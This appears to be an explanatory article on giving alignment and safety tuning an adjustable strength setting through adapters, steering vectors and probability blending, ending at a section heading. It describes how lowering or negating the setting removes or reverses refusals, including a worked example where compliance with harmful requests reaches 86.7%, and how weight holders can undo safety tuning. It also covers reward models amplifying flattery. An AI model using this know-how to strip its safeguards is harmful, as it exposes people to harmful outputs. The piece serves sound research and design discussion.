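# Alignment tuning with a strength setting that users can change

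## What a strength setting on alignment tuning is

Alignment tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it which answers people prefer and which requests it should decline. A strength setting is a number, s, that scales the effect of that tuning after training. The model behaves as its developer intended at s = 1 and as if it had never been tuned this way at s = 0. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the tuning, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values reverse it. This works only if the developer keeps the result of the tuning in a separable part of the model, called the alignment component.

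Some researchers want to let users change this number. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared it to temperature, the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar control for end users.

### Training, weights and activations

A language model reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Its developer builds it in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

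Preference tuning comes later in training. People compare answers, or a reward model (a second model that imitates people's ratings) scores them, and further training makes the higher-rated kind of answer more likely. The usual methods also penalise the model for drifting far from where it started. The size of that penalty determines how strong the tuning is, and Zhu and colleagues point out that finding a good value often takes trial and error. A strength setting postpones part of that choice until the model is in use.

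Safety tuning applies much the same methods to different examples. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) defines the aim of this tuning as a model that refuses or redirects unsafe requests. The two kinds of tuning overlap in practice. For example, in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a safety component at Apple on a collection of human preferences about both helpful and harmless answers.

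"Untuned" here means the model before the particular tuning in question, and that model may have had plenty of other training. The untuned model of Zhu and colleagues could already follow instructions. Krishna and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, whose makers had tuned it to do what people ask but had given it no explicit safety training. Setting s to 0 gives the user the untuned model, and how useful or dangerous that model is depends on the developer's earlier choices.

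A developer can attach an alignment component to a model's weights or to its activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between the model's processing units. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every request. Activations are the numbers the model's layers compute while processing a particular text, so they change from one request to the next. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "residual stream" for the running representation that each layer passes to the next.

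### The adapter and the steering vector

For the weights, the standard component is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A model stores its weights in large matrices, and full fine-tuning can alter every number in them. Hu and colleagues left the original matrix W₀ untouched and trained two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. With a strength setting in front of that product, the model computes with

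W = W₀ + s·BA

The original method also multiplies BA by a fixed constant. If BA includes that constant, s = 1 gives the adapter exactly as trained.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 (the rank is the narrow dimension that B and A share) needs only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 1/128 as many, by the counting rule in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026). For GPT-3, which took up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues produced a 35-megabyte adapter, a file that is easy to ship separately or leave out. They had guessed that the change a model undergoes in adaptation is simple enough to fit into very few dimensions, and on the models they tried, adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

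Steering leaves the weights alone and shifts the activations while the model runs. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, and v is a direction that goes with the wanted behaviour, the software replaces h with

h′ = h + s·v

and the remaining layers carry on from the shifted values. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses this form for the simplest of its methods. To find v, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting groups of examples, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

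The value 1 is better defined for an adapter than for a steering vector, because training determines what a full-strength adapter is. A steering vector can have any length (the one in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has length one by construction), so the developer has to find by experiment which multiple of it counts as the intended strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies that found steering fragile and highly sensitive to the strength, with one fixed value often working poorly across varied inputs.

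In another design, the component consists of added layers or a small side network, and the software blends the component's predictions with the untuned model's in proportion to s. Zhu and colleagues built components of this kind, as did Krishna and colleagues.

### The four regions of strength

Take a single number in a weight matrix. Suppose it is 0.50 in the untuned model and the adapter contributes 0.04.

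| Strength | Example | The model uses | Effect on the tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | s = −1 | 0.46 | Reverses it (negation) |
| From 0 to 1 | s = 0.5 | 0.52 | Weakens it; at exactly 0, removes it |
| 1 | s = 1 | 0.54 | Applies it as intended |
| Above 1 | s = 2 | 0.58 | Exaggerates it |

The arithmetic is linear, but the changed numbers pass through many layers of nonlinear computation before the model produces an answer, so doubling s need not double any effect a user would notice. The effect in each region has to be measured, though the probability formula in the next section predicts part of it.

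Zhu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, at five strengths on Arena-Hard and GSM8K. Arena-Hard is a set of open-ended requests, and another model judges the answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Strength s | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 77.8 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 69.0 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 65.5 |

The preference score keeps rising a little way past the intended strength and then levels off, while the mathematics score falls the whole way. In a second model from the same study, Llama3.1-8B, the mathematics score rose slightly up to s = 1 and fell only beyond it. The curve therefore depends on the model and component, and a developer cannot assume its shape in advance.

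At settings below 0, the software subtracts the component instead of adding it. With safety tuning, this pushes the model further from the refusals it learned than removing the tuning would. Neither formula prevents this, so any limit has to be set in the software. Krishna and colleagues, for example, confined their parameter to the range between untuned and fully tuned.

### Why an ordinary release has no dial

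A developer who wants only one strength gains little by keeping W₀ and BA separate. Before deployment, the developer can compute W₀ + BA once and store the merged weights in a file. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) presents merging as the step between training an adapter and deploying the model. Merging is attractive because the merged model runs as fast as the model without the adapter.

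In the example above, the merged file stores only 0.54, not the 0.50 and 0.04 that were added to get it, so there is no s to adjust. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W₀, but only someone who still has BA can do this. Tuning that changes all the weights directly never produces a separate part. More generally, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse and methods that leave the original model intact as easy to reverse.

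### Filters and requests in a prompt

A product's "safety setting" often controls a content filter rather than an alignment component. A content filter is separate software that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks harmful material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such filters as part of the system around a model; ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5 is a model inside it. Lowering s weakens the model's own refusals without changing the filter, and loosening the filter doesn't affect those refusals. Filters also require more computation. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a filter as large as the model it guards doubles the computation, which is a reason to want the safety behaviour inside the model.

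A strength setting also differs from a request in a prompt, because it changes the computation that processes the request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that no instruction can override and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change by asking. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite the default against abuse, but a user who asks for help with a bomb should be refused. Either request is only more text for the model to process, and the response still depends on tuning at full strength.

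Some designs fall in between. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) reports on a model trained to switch among three safety modes, one of them unfiltered and meant for testing, when a special token appears in the input. *MOSAIC* (2026) stores each safety policy in a few learned tokens, which software can add or leave out. Both allow adjustment without retraining, but they offer a choice of separate modes or policies, whereas s is a sliding scale.

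### Who can move the setting

Four parties may control s. The developer trains the model and decides what range of s to offer. An operator is a business that runs the model and offers it to others in a product. The end user types the requests. A weight holder is anyone who has a copy of the model's weights and can run and change them freely.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) shows how the first three can fit together. It covers adjustment by instruction, but the same structure would work equally well for a numerical setting. Operators customise the model within bounds that Anthropic sets, users adjust it further within the operator's bounds, and an operator cannot give users more latitude than it has. With a strength setting, a developer might let operators choose any value from, say, 0.7 to 1.2, and a cautious operator might let users choose only from 0.9 to 1.

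This nesting works as long as the model runs on a computer that someone else controls. A limit in an interface binds the end user because the interface is the user's only way in. It does not bind a weight holder, who can run the same weights under different software and put any value into the formula. Someone who downloads an open model to a home computer is weight holder, operator and end user at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall weights after their release, and that people who have them can undo safety tuning by further training. Merging the tuning into the weights therefore only gives a determined weight holder some extra work.

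### Why developers want one

The most obvious reason for a strength setting is that a single standard doesn't suit everyone. Anthropic gives the example of a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and potential overdoses. Refusing could be unhelpful and paternalistic if the user is a nurse, but answering could harm a user who isn't one and is in danger, so no fixed level of caution is right for both. Zhu and colleagues observe more broadly that the best strength varies with culture, ethical outlook and the individual.

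Another motive is to reduce the cost of updates. Krishna and colleagues argue that when safety behaviour sits in the same weights as everything else, the developer has to retrain and redeploy the whole instruction-following model to respond to a new threat or a changed norm. With a separate component, the developer can update that part alone. This is an argument for separability, and a developer could get the benefit without letting anyone else change s.

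Alignment tuning can also reduce a model's other abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. When Krishna and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B conventional safety tuning, its score on StrongREJECT, a test of how far a model assists with harmful requests, dropped from 0.58 to 0.04. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also fell, from 7.07 to 6.37, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 51.2 to 46.0. *Safety Tax* (2025) found a similar tradeoff in models trained to reason step by step: safety tuning restored the safety that reasoning training had eroded, but weakened the models' reasoning. A lower s might restore some of the lost ability for users whose requests carry little risk.

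How much this last motive matters depends on the model. Krishna and colleagues, who used a small model, call the tax particularly relevant in smaller models. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety tuning, and proposes a training method meant to prevent that drop. Better training may shrink the tax, but nurses and vulnerable strangers will still want different answers.

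These are reasons to let some people, in some circumstances, move the setting somewhat away from 1, but not to give everyone the whole scale. Both formulas accept any number, so a developer has to find out whether it can offer only the useful part of the range, and whether that limit would still hold once the weights are public.

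## What each value of the setting does to the model's answers

A language model gives every possible answer to a request some probability, and tuning shifts those probabilities. A short formula predicts the shift at any strength from just the probabilities in the untuned and tuned models. Its assumptions hold only approximately in real training, but it explains the setting's broad behaviour, including why a negative value is more dangerous than no tuning.

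### Deriving the formula

Write p₀(y) for the probability that the untuned model gives answer y to some request, and p₁(y) for the same probability in the tuned model. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for that answer. Preference tuning usually tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × drift

The number β sets how heavily tuning penalizes drift from the untuned model, so a large β keeps the tuned model close to the untuned one. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p₁(y)/p₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers, where p₁(y) and p₀(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the tuned and untuned models. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise.

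Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this objective to tune OpenAI's GPT-2, and they give the best possible solution:

p₁(y) = p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Tuning multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant Z then makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof that the right-hand side, p*, is the unique best choice. For any candidate p, the quantity to maximise equals β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. β·log Z is the same for every candidate, and the KL divergence is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise.

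Now scale the tuning by s. Multiplying the reward by s has the same effect as dividing the penalty by s, and both give

pₛ(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(s·r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": work out the right-hand side for every answer, then divide each by the total. This version still contains the reward, which people who use a finished model rarely have. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to eliminate it. Rearranging the solution for p₁ shows that exp(r(y)/β) equals Z·p₁(y)/p₀(y). Substituting this gives

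pₛ(y) ∝ p₀(y)·(p₁(y)/p₀(y))ˢ

The factor Zˢ drops out because it is the same for every answer. Using the result doesn't require the reward model or even the value of β. Setting s = 0.5 gives the model that the developer would have got by training with twice the penalty, and setting s = 2 gives the one they would have got with half the penalty.

Since the formula only multiplies probabilities, it can't supply knowledge that both models lack. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that tuning under a strong drift penalty mainly reweights answers that the untuned model could already give, although a rare answer with a high reward can become common.

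### A worked example

In an invented example, an untuned model given a harmful request refuses 30% of the time, answers partly 30% of the time and complies fully 40% of the time. The tuned model refuses 90% of the time, answers partly 8% of the time and complies fully 2% of the time.

The ratios p₁/p₀ are 3 for refusing, 0.267 for answering partly and 0.05 for complying. At s = −1, the formula divides each p₀ by its ratio, which gives 0.30/3 = 0.1, 0.30/0.267 = 1.125 and 0.40/0.05 = 8. The total is 9.225, so the probability of compliance is 8/9.225, or 86.7%. The same steps give the other rows.

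| Strength s | Refuses | Answers partly | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 68.0% | 20.3% | 11.7% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| −1 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Halving the strength raises compliance almost sixfold, while the refusal rate falls from 90% to 68%. A developer who tracks only refusals might therefore underestimate the change.

The pattern in the table is easier to see in odds. At s = 0, the untuned model complies 4 times for every 3 refusals. Each increase of 1 in s divides those odds by 60 (3/0.05), so they are 1 to 45 at s = 1 and 1 to 2,700 at s = 2. The formula has no floor at zero, so lowering s from 0 to −1 multiplies the odds by 60, to 80 to 1.

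Stronger safety tuning of the same untuned model could produce a model that, at s = 1, refuses 95% of the time, partly answers 4.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time.

| Strength s | Compliance, original tuning | Compliance, stronger tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| −1 | 86.7% | 98.8% |

When the setting s is above zero, the model with the stronger tuning is safer than the one with the weaker tuning. At zero the two models are identical, because neither tuning component has any effect. Below zero the model with the stronger tuning does more harm, because a negative value reverses the tuning rather than just removing it. To make harmful answers rare, the component must distinguish them from harmless ones, and the better it does so, the more precisely a negative setting favours the harmful ones.

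### Reversal in real models

*Emulated Disalignment* found the same relation in practice: *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) reports that safer tuned models became more harmful when reversed.

OpenAI had already reversed a reward by accident in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue fiction in a positive, happy tone. Human labellers compared possible continuations, with instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that such an error would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. The model was therefore trained towards negative sentiment while staying close to natural language, as the formula describes at s = −1.

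The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The paper suggests that the problem could have been prevented by letting any labeller halt a run, much as the stop cord does on Toyota's assembly lines.

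The labellers had ranked explicit text lowest, so the reversed model, which was trained towards the lowest scores, produced explicit text. The accident took a whole training run to have this effect. With a strength setting, a misplaced minus sign could have a similar effect immediately.

### From whole answers to single tokens

The formula applies to complete answers, but there are far too many possible answers to calculate a probability for each. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each token in turn. For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In terms of these scores, the formula becomes a weighted sum:

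blended score = (1 − s)·untuned score + s·tuned score

This is simple to compute, but it does not always match the exact formula. The token-by-token method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after each token, whereas the exact formula rescales once, over complete answers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for the related case of raising one model's probabilities to a power, that the two methods agree only if the product of the rescaling factors is the same for every answer. In Liu and colleagues' blend, every factor is 1 when s is 0 or 1, so the token-by-token method is exact at those two settings but can differ from the formula at others.

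*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) works through a small example in which a model has two tokens, a and b, and writes answers two tokens long. The first token is a 60% of the time. After a, the second token is a 90% of the time, and after b, either token is equally likely. The example squares the model's probabilities, which is what the strength formula does at s = 2 if the untuned model gives every answer the same probability. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives those beginning with b a combined probability of 21.3%, while squaring token by token gives them 30.8%.

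The difference arises at the first token. The token-by-token method compares 0.6 with 0.4 and ignores what comes next. The exact method also accounts for the two answers that begin with b, which split their probability evenly, so each has little weight after squaring. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that an exact choice requires information about the possible continuations of every candidate token, which takes a lot of computation to get.

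Some methods reduce the error. *Power-SMC* (2026) draws tokens with a method that takes little compute, then reweights the partial answers so that their distribution approaches the exact one. *REAR* (2026) scores whole answers or segments after the model has written them. Its strength parameter is the ratio of preference strength in use to preference strength in training. Both methods take more work than adding two sets of scores.

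### Decoding-time Realignment in practice

Liu and colleagues wanted to spare developers from training a new model for every penalty they considered, so they compared blended models with retrained ones. Another language model judged their summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts at strengths from 0.5 to 10. The blended and retrained models won at similar rates, even above s = 1, and both sets of results showed that the original tuning had been too weak.

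A different measure was less favourable. The researchers counted how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The blended and retrained models had similar results at low strengths, but the gap widened as s rose. Evidently, a judge's overall verdict may not reflect a difference in the underlying probabilities.

The study's best-known example uses two published versions of Zephyr-7B, one from before preference tuning and one from after, and a request for help making a fake credit card.

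| Strength s | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives instructions |
| 1/6 | Says it does not condone crime, then offers a general overview |
| 1 | Advises strongly against it and mentions legal consequences |
| 10 | Warns against it, but runs words together and begins to lose coherence |

These are single answers to a single request, so they illustrate the range but don't measure it. At 1/6, the model expresses disapproval but helps anyway, so a test that looked only for disapproving phrases would wrongly count this answer as a refusal.

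Text breaks down at s = 10 because high strengths magnify small errors along with the intended effect. Suppose a sensible next token has probability 0.5 in both models, while a nonsensical one has probability 0.0001 in the untuned model and, through some quirk of training, 0.0003 in the tuned model. At s = 1 the nonsensical token is too unlikely to matter. At s = 10 the formula multiplies its untuned probability by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes it about twelve times as likely as the sensible one.

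Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline in a task where a model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding any of its own. Near s = 0 it invented extra arguments. At s = 2 it rewrote the list faithfully, and at s = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

Moderate changes in strength can be worthwhile. The researchers tested Zephyr on MT-Bench, the conversation test, at eleven strengths between 0 and 2. The score was close to its peak at s = 1 and not much lower at s = 0.5. They then trained a new version with the penalty that corresponds to s = 0.5. It scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the untuned model's ability in mathematics.

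Blending requires software to run both models for every token, which doubles the time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers can avoid this by using the blend only to find a good strength, then training one ordinary model at that value. Later methods keep the strength adjustable without a second model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* describes training one model to imitate the blend, and Zhu and colleagues built the setting into the model.

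### The same setting in image models

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the model computes a direction in which to change the picture. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) run an untuned and a tuned model together and follow the direction (1 − s)·untuned + s·tuned. They derive the same link between s and the drift penalty, which becomes β/s, and call the result a "slider" for alignment strength.

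The plainest test used a model that other researchers had tuned to make images that are hard to compress. The measure of this property rose from 1.14 at s = 0.4 to 1.35 at s = 1 and 1.43 at s = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at s = 3. In another test, with a model tuned to render written words correctly, accuracy kept improving as s increased, but the pictures became less attractive.

| Strength s | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
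|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 1 | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes before s = 1, but the images keep getting less attractive at higher settings. None of these tests involves harmful images, so they support the general idea of a scale more than any claim about safety. They do show that s = 1, the point where the developer stopped training, is not necessarily the best value.

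### When the formula fails

This method can blend any two models, however they were trained. The blend matches a model retrained with a different penalty only if the tuned model exactly maximizes reward minus drift.

Real training falls short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested their method on a task whose reward they knew exactly, which let them estimate the optimum. After 2 million practice continuations, the tuned models were still well below it, though more training closed most of the gap. In a model that falls short, the ratio p₁/p₀ reflects accidents of training as well as the reward, and s scales both.

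Some training methods do not aim for this optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) mentions two successful recipes for reasoning models, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that have no drift penalty, and others that keep updating the model from which they measure drift. In both cases, s has no fixed penalty to rescale. GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same request, does include a penalty, but *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) found that the penalty's effective weight shrinks as the model concentrates on one answer.

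Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO does not fit their derivation, yet their method worked on an image model tuned with GRPO. An automatic judge preferred the images at s = 1.4 to those at s = 1 about 75% of the time. A setting can be useful even where the theory does not apply, but its developer then has to rely on measurements alone.

#### Tuning that also taught helpfulness

When one component mixes helpfulness with safety, a user who lowers s to get fewer refusals may also get worse answers to ordinary questions.

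Reversing the tuning is less effective when the component carries both safety and quality tuning. In the first worked example, the compliant answers can be divided into competent and careless ones. The untuned model might give each kind 20% of the time, while the tuned model, which still prefers quality when it complies, might give competent answers 1.5% of the time and careless ones 0.5%. At s = −1, the model would then comply about 90% of the time, but three quarters of its compliant answers would be careless. A component that carries only safety tuning does not offer this protection.

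Liu and colleagues also derived a version for several rewards, each with its own strength. With one model tuned for helpfulness and another for safety, the formula becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)·(p_help(y)/p₀(y))ᵃ·(p_safe(y)/p₀(y))ᵇ

where a and b are the two strengths. A developer could then fix a at 1 and let users adjust only b, or the reverse. This requires a separately tuned model for each reward, and the separation is only as good as the training data, since people's ratings for helpfulness may also reflect their views about harm.

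#### A reward that measures something else

The formula increases whatever the reward model scores highly, which may not be what the developer intended. Liu and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude reward that favored summaries of a certain length. As s rose, more summaries had the right length, but overall quality fell.

Flattery is a more realistic case. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

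The same study shows how such a bias affects behaviour. When s is small, the rate of any behaviour changes by about

(s/β) × covariance of the behaviour with the reward

where the covariance describes how far the behaviour and high scores go together among the untuned model's answers. If flattering answers tend to score well, raising s produces more flattery, whatever the developer meant the tuning to do. Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by a related method, drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The more answers they drew, the more often the model endorsed errors on questions where the reward favoured endorsement, and the less often on the rest.

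At high strengths, exceptionally high scores matter more than the average score. Even if corrections usually score better than flattery, a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate the model's output. Flattery could then fall below the untuned level at a moderate strength and rise above it at a high one. A test at s = 1 would not reveal this, so a developer who offers values above 1 has to test them separately.

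#### Scaling weights instead of probabilities

A strength setting on an adapter or steering vector departs further from the formula because it scales weights or activations, which the rest of the model then converts into probabilities. Liu and colleagues tried a version of this with Zephyr by blending the two models' weights. This worked and avoided the extra computation of running both models, but it performed worse than blending their outputs.

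## Packaging the tuning as a weight adapter

Scaling weights avoids running two models, but the probability formula no longer predicts the result, so researchers have to measure it in experiments. They first tested toxicity and simple skills, and later safety tuning.

### Subtracting one model from another

A developer who still has the original model can recover the tuning by subtraction. Write θ₀ for all the weights of the untuned model and θ₁ for those of the tuned model. The component is

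τ = θ₁ − θ₀

and the model at strength s uses the weights

θ₀ + s·τ

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues called this difference a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The subtraction pairs each weight with the weight in the same position in the other model, so the two models need the same architecture. In all of these early experiments, the models also came from the same starting weights.

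Ilharco and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 Large on abusive online comments, which made it more toxic. They then computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model to make that model less toxic. In this use of negation, the vector carries an unwanted behaviour, so the negative end of the scale is safer. The table compares the result with other ways of reducing toxicity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

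| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The last version produced no toxic text because it could no longer produce language. Subtraction did better than training on clean comments. A random vector of the same size had no effect on either measure, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

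The same method made an image model worse at eight chosen tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. Average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general test of image recognition fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The original model had never been specially trained on the eight tasks, so subtracting the vector removed ability it already had. Setting a safety component's strength below zero could likewise remove refusals that the untuned model had learned elsewhere.

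### Arithmetic on adapters

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, carried the idea over to adapters. They had to deal with a trap in the notation. Flipping the sign of every number in both of an adapter's matrices changes nothing, because

(−B)(−A) = BA

To reverse the adapter, the software must negate either B or A, but not both. Scaling should also apply to only one matrix. Multiplying both by 0.5 reduces the product to a quarter, and multiplying both by 2 quadruples it. In general, multiplying both by a setting s scales the product by s², so −1 would have the same effect as 1.

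With the sign handled correctly, Zhang and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment. Subtracting a toxic adapter from GPT-2 Large at s = −1 cut toxic outputs from 5.8% to 0.1% and raised perplexity only from 16.44 to 16.67. Subtracting a full task vector at a strength of −0.5 left 2.0% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 16.94. They suspected that subtracting adapters harms the model's other abilities less because adapters change far fewer parameters.

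They also tried a larger, instruction-following model, Alpaca-LoRA. On 100 instructions that invited toxic answers, the share of toxic outputs fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 ordinary instructions, GPT-4's helpfulness score for the answers fell from 7.87 to 7.63.

These results do not carry over to every model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B. The paper's explanation is that the toxic vector overlapped heavily with vectors for unrelated skills, so subtracting enough of it to reduce toxicity also damaged those skills. Subtracting only the part specific to toxicity worked better. Finding that part involved comparing the toxic vector with seven others, including ones from models trained on physics books and Roman novels, so the method requires a collection of other fine-tuned models and an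 extra step of analysis.

### Why doubling the weights need not double the behaviour

A neural network contains units that respond only when their input passes a threshold. A simple one multiplies its input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Suppose one such unit has a weight of −0.2 in the untuned model and the adapter adds 0.5. At strength s, the weight is −0.2 + 0.5s.

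| Strength s | Weight | Output for input 1 | Output for input −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

When the input is 1, the adapter raises the output by 0.3 at full strength and by 0.8 at double strength, nearly three times as much. Reversing the adapter has no effect because the unit's output was already zero. When the input is −1, full strength lowers the output by 0.2, double strength lowers it no further, and reversal raises it by 0.5. The same weight change therefore has a different response curve for each input.

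An adapter usually changes several layers of such units, and a later layer multiplies the output of an earlier one, so the effect also includes terms in s², s³ and so on. If the change is small enough that few units cross their thresholds, behaviour may change roughly in proportion to s. This is not assured at values of s far from those a developer has measured.

### Adapters as safety patches

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on safety adapters in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained an adapter for each of three instruction-following models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. They then attacked the models with other jailbreaks and measured their general abilities. For comparison, they also trained all of each model's weights on the same data, with and without 12,000 ordinary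 examples mixed in to protect those abilities.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the trade. The attacks are from a test called WildJailbreak, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Successful attacks | MT-Bench (conversation) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety tuning | 40.05% | 7.65 | 71.2 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.80% | 7.64 | 70.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.64 | 60.4 |
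| All weights, safety and ordinary data | 16.25% | 6.80 | 61.4 |

Training all the weights on safety data stopped nearly every attack but lowered the model's mathematics score by more than ten points. The adapter stopped fewer attacks but kept almost all of the model's ability. It also beat the mixed training on every measure in the table, although it was trained without ordinary examples.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with successful attacks falling from 18.30% to 0.45% and the MT-Bench score from 7.43 to 7.31. On Mistral-7B, successful attacks fell from 56.70% to 7.15%, but the MT-Bench score dropped further than Llama's, from 6.55 to 6.20, and the knowledge score fell from 56.81 to 53.36.

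The training method also mattered. Mou and colleagues trained other adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate reward model. On Qwen, the DPO adapter preserved general ability but reduced the share of successful attacks only to 29.40%.

Developers usually discover new attacks after release, so the researchers also tested whether they could patch a model repeatedly. They split fifteen types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. Over the three rounds, the attack success rate on Qwen fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, then 21.70%, then 14.55%, and its final MT-Bench score was 7.63. This suggests that a separate component could save developers from retraining the whole model. However, the attacks came from a fixed collection, and real attackers would adapt to each patch.

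Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found much the same in two models that reason step by step before answering, one with 7 billion weights and one with 14 billion. They trained adapters on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested the models on mathematics, science and programming. The best 7B versions matched or exceeded the original model's reasoning on every task, with a safety score about 0.03 below that of full fine-tuning. The researchers saved a version after each of ten passes through the data, and picking the best of ten somewhat inflates the 7B result. The 14B model lost a little reasoning ability and was about as safe as the fully fine-tuned version.

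An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, such an adapter adds 8,192 numbers. Refusing harmful requests therefore seems to be a simple change to make to a capable model, which helps a developer who wants a small, detachable component.

These experiments compare an adapter at s = 1 with no adapter. They are good evidence for putting safety tuning in an adapter, but they do not show what happens at s = 0.5 or 1.5. At s = 0, Qwen2.5-7B still resists about 60% of these attacks, because its makers had already given it safety training.

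### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

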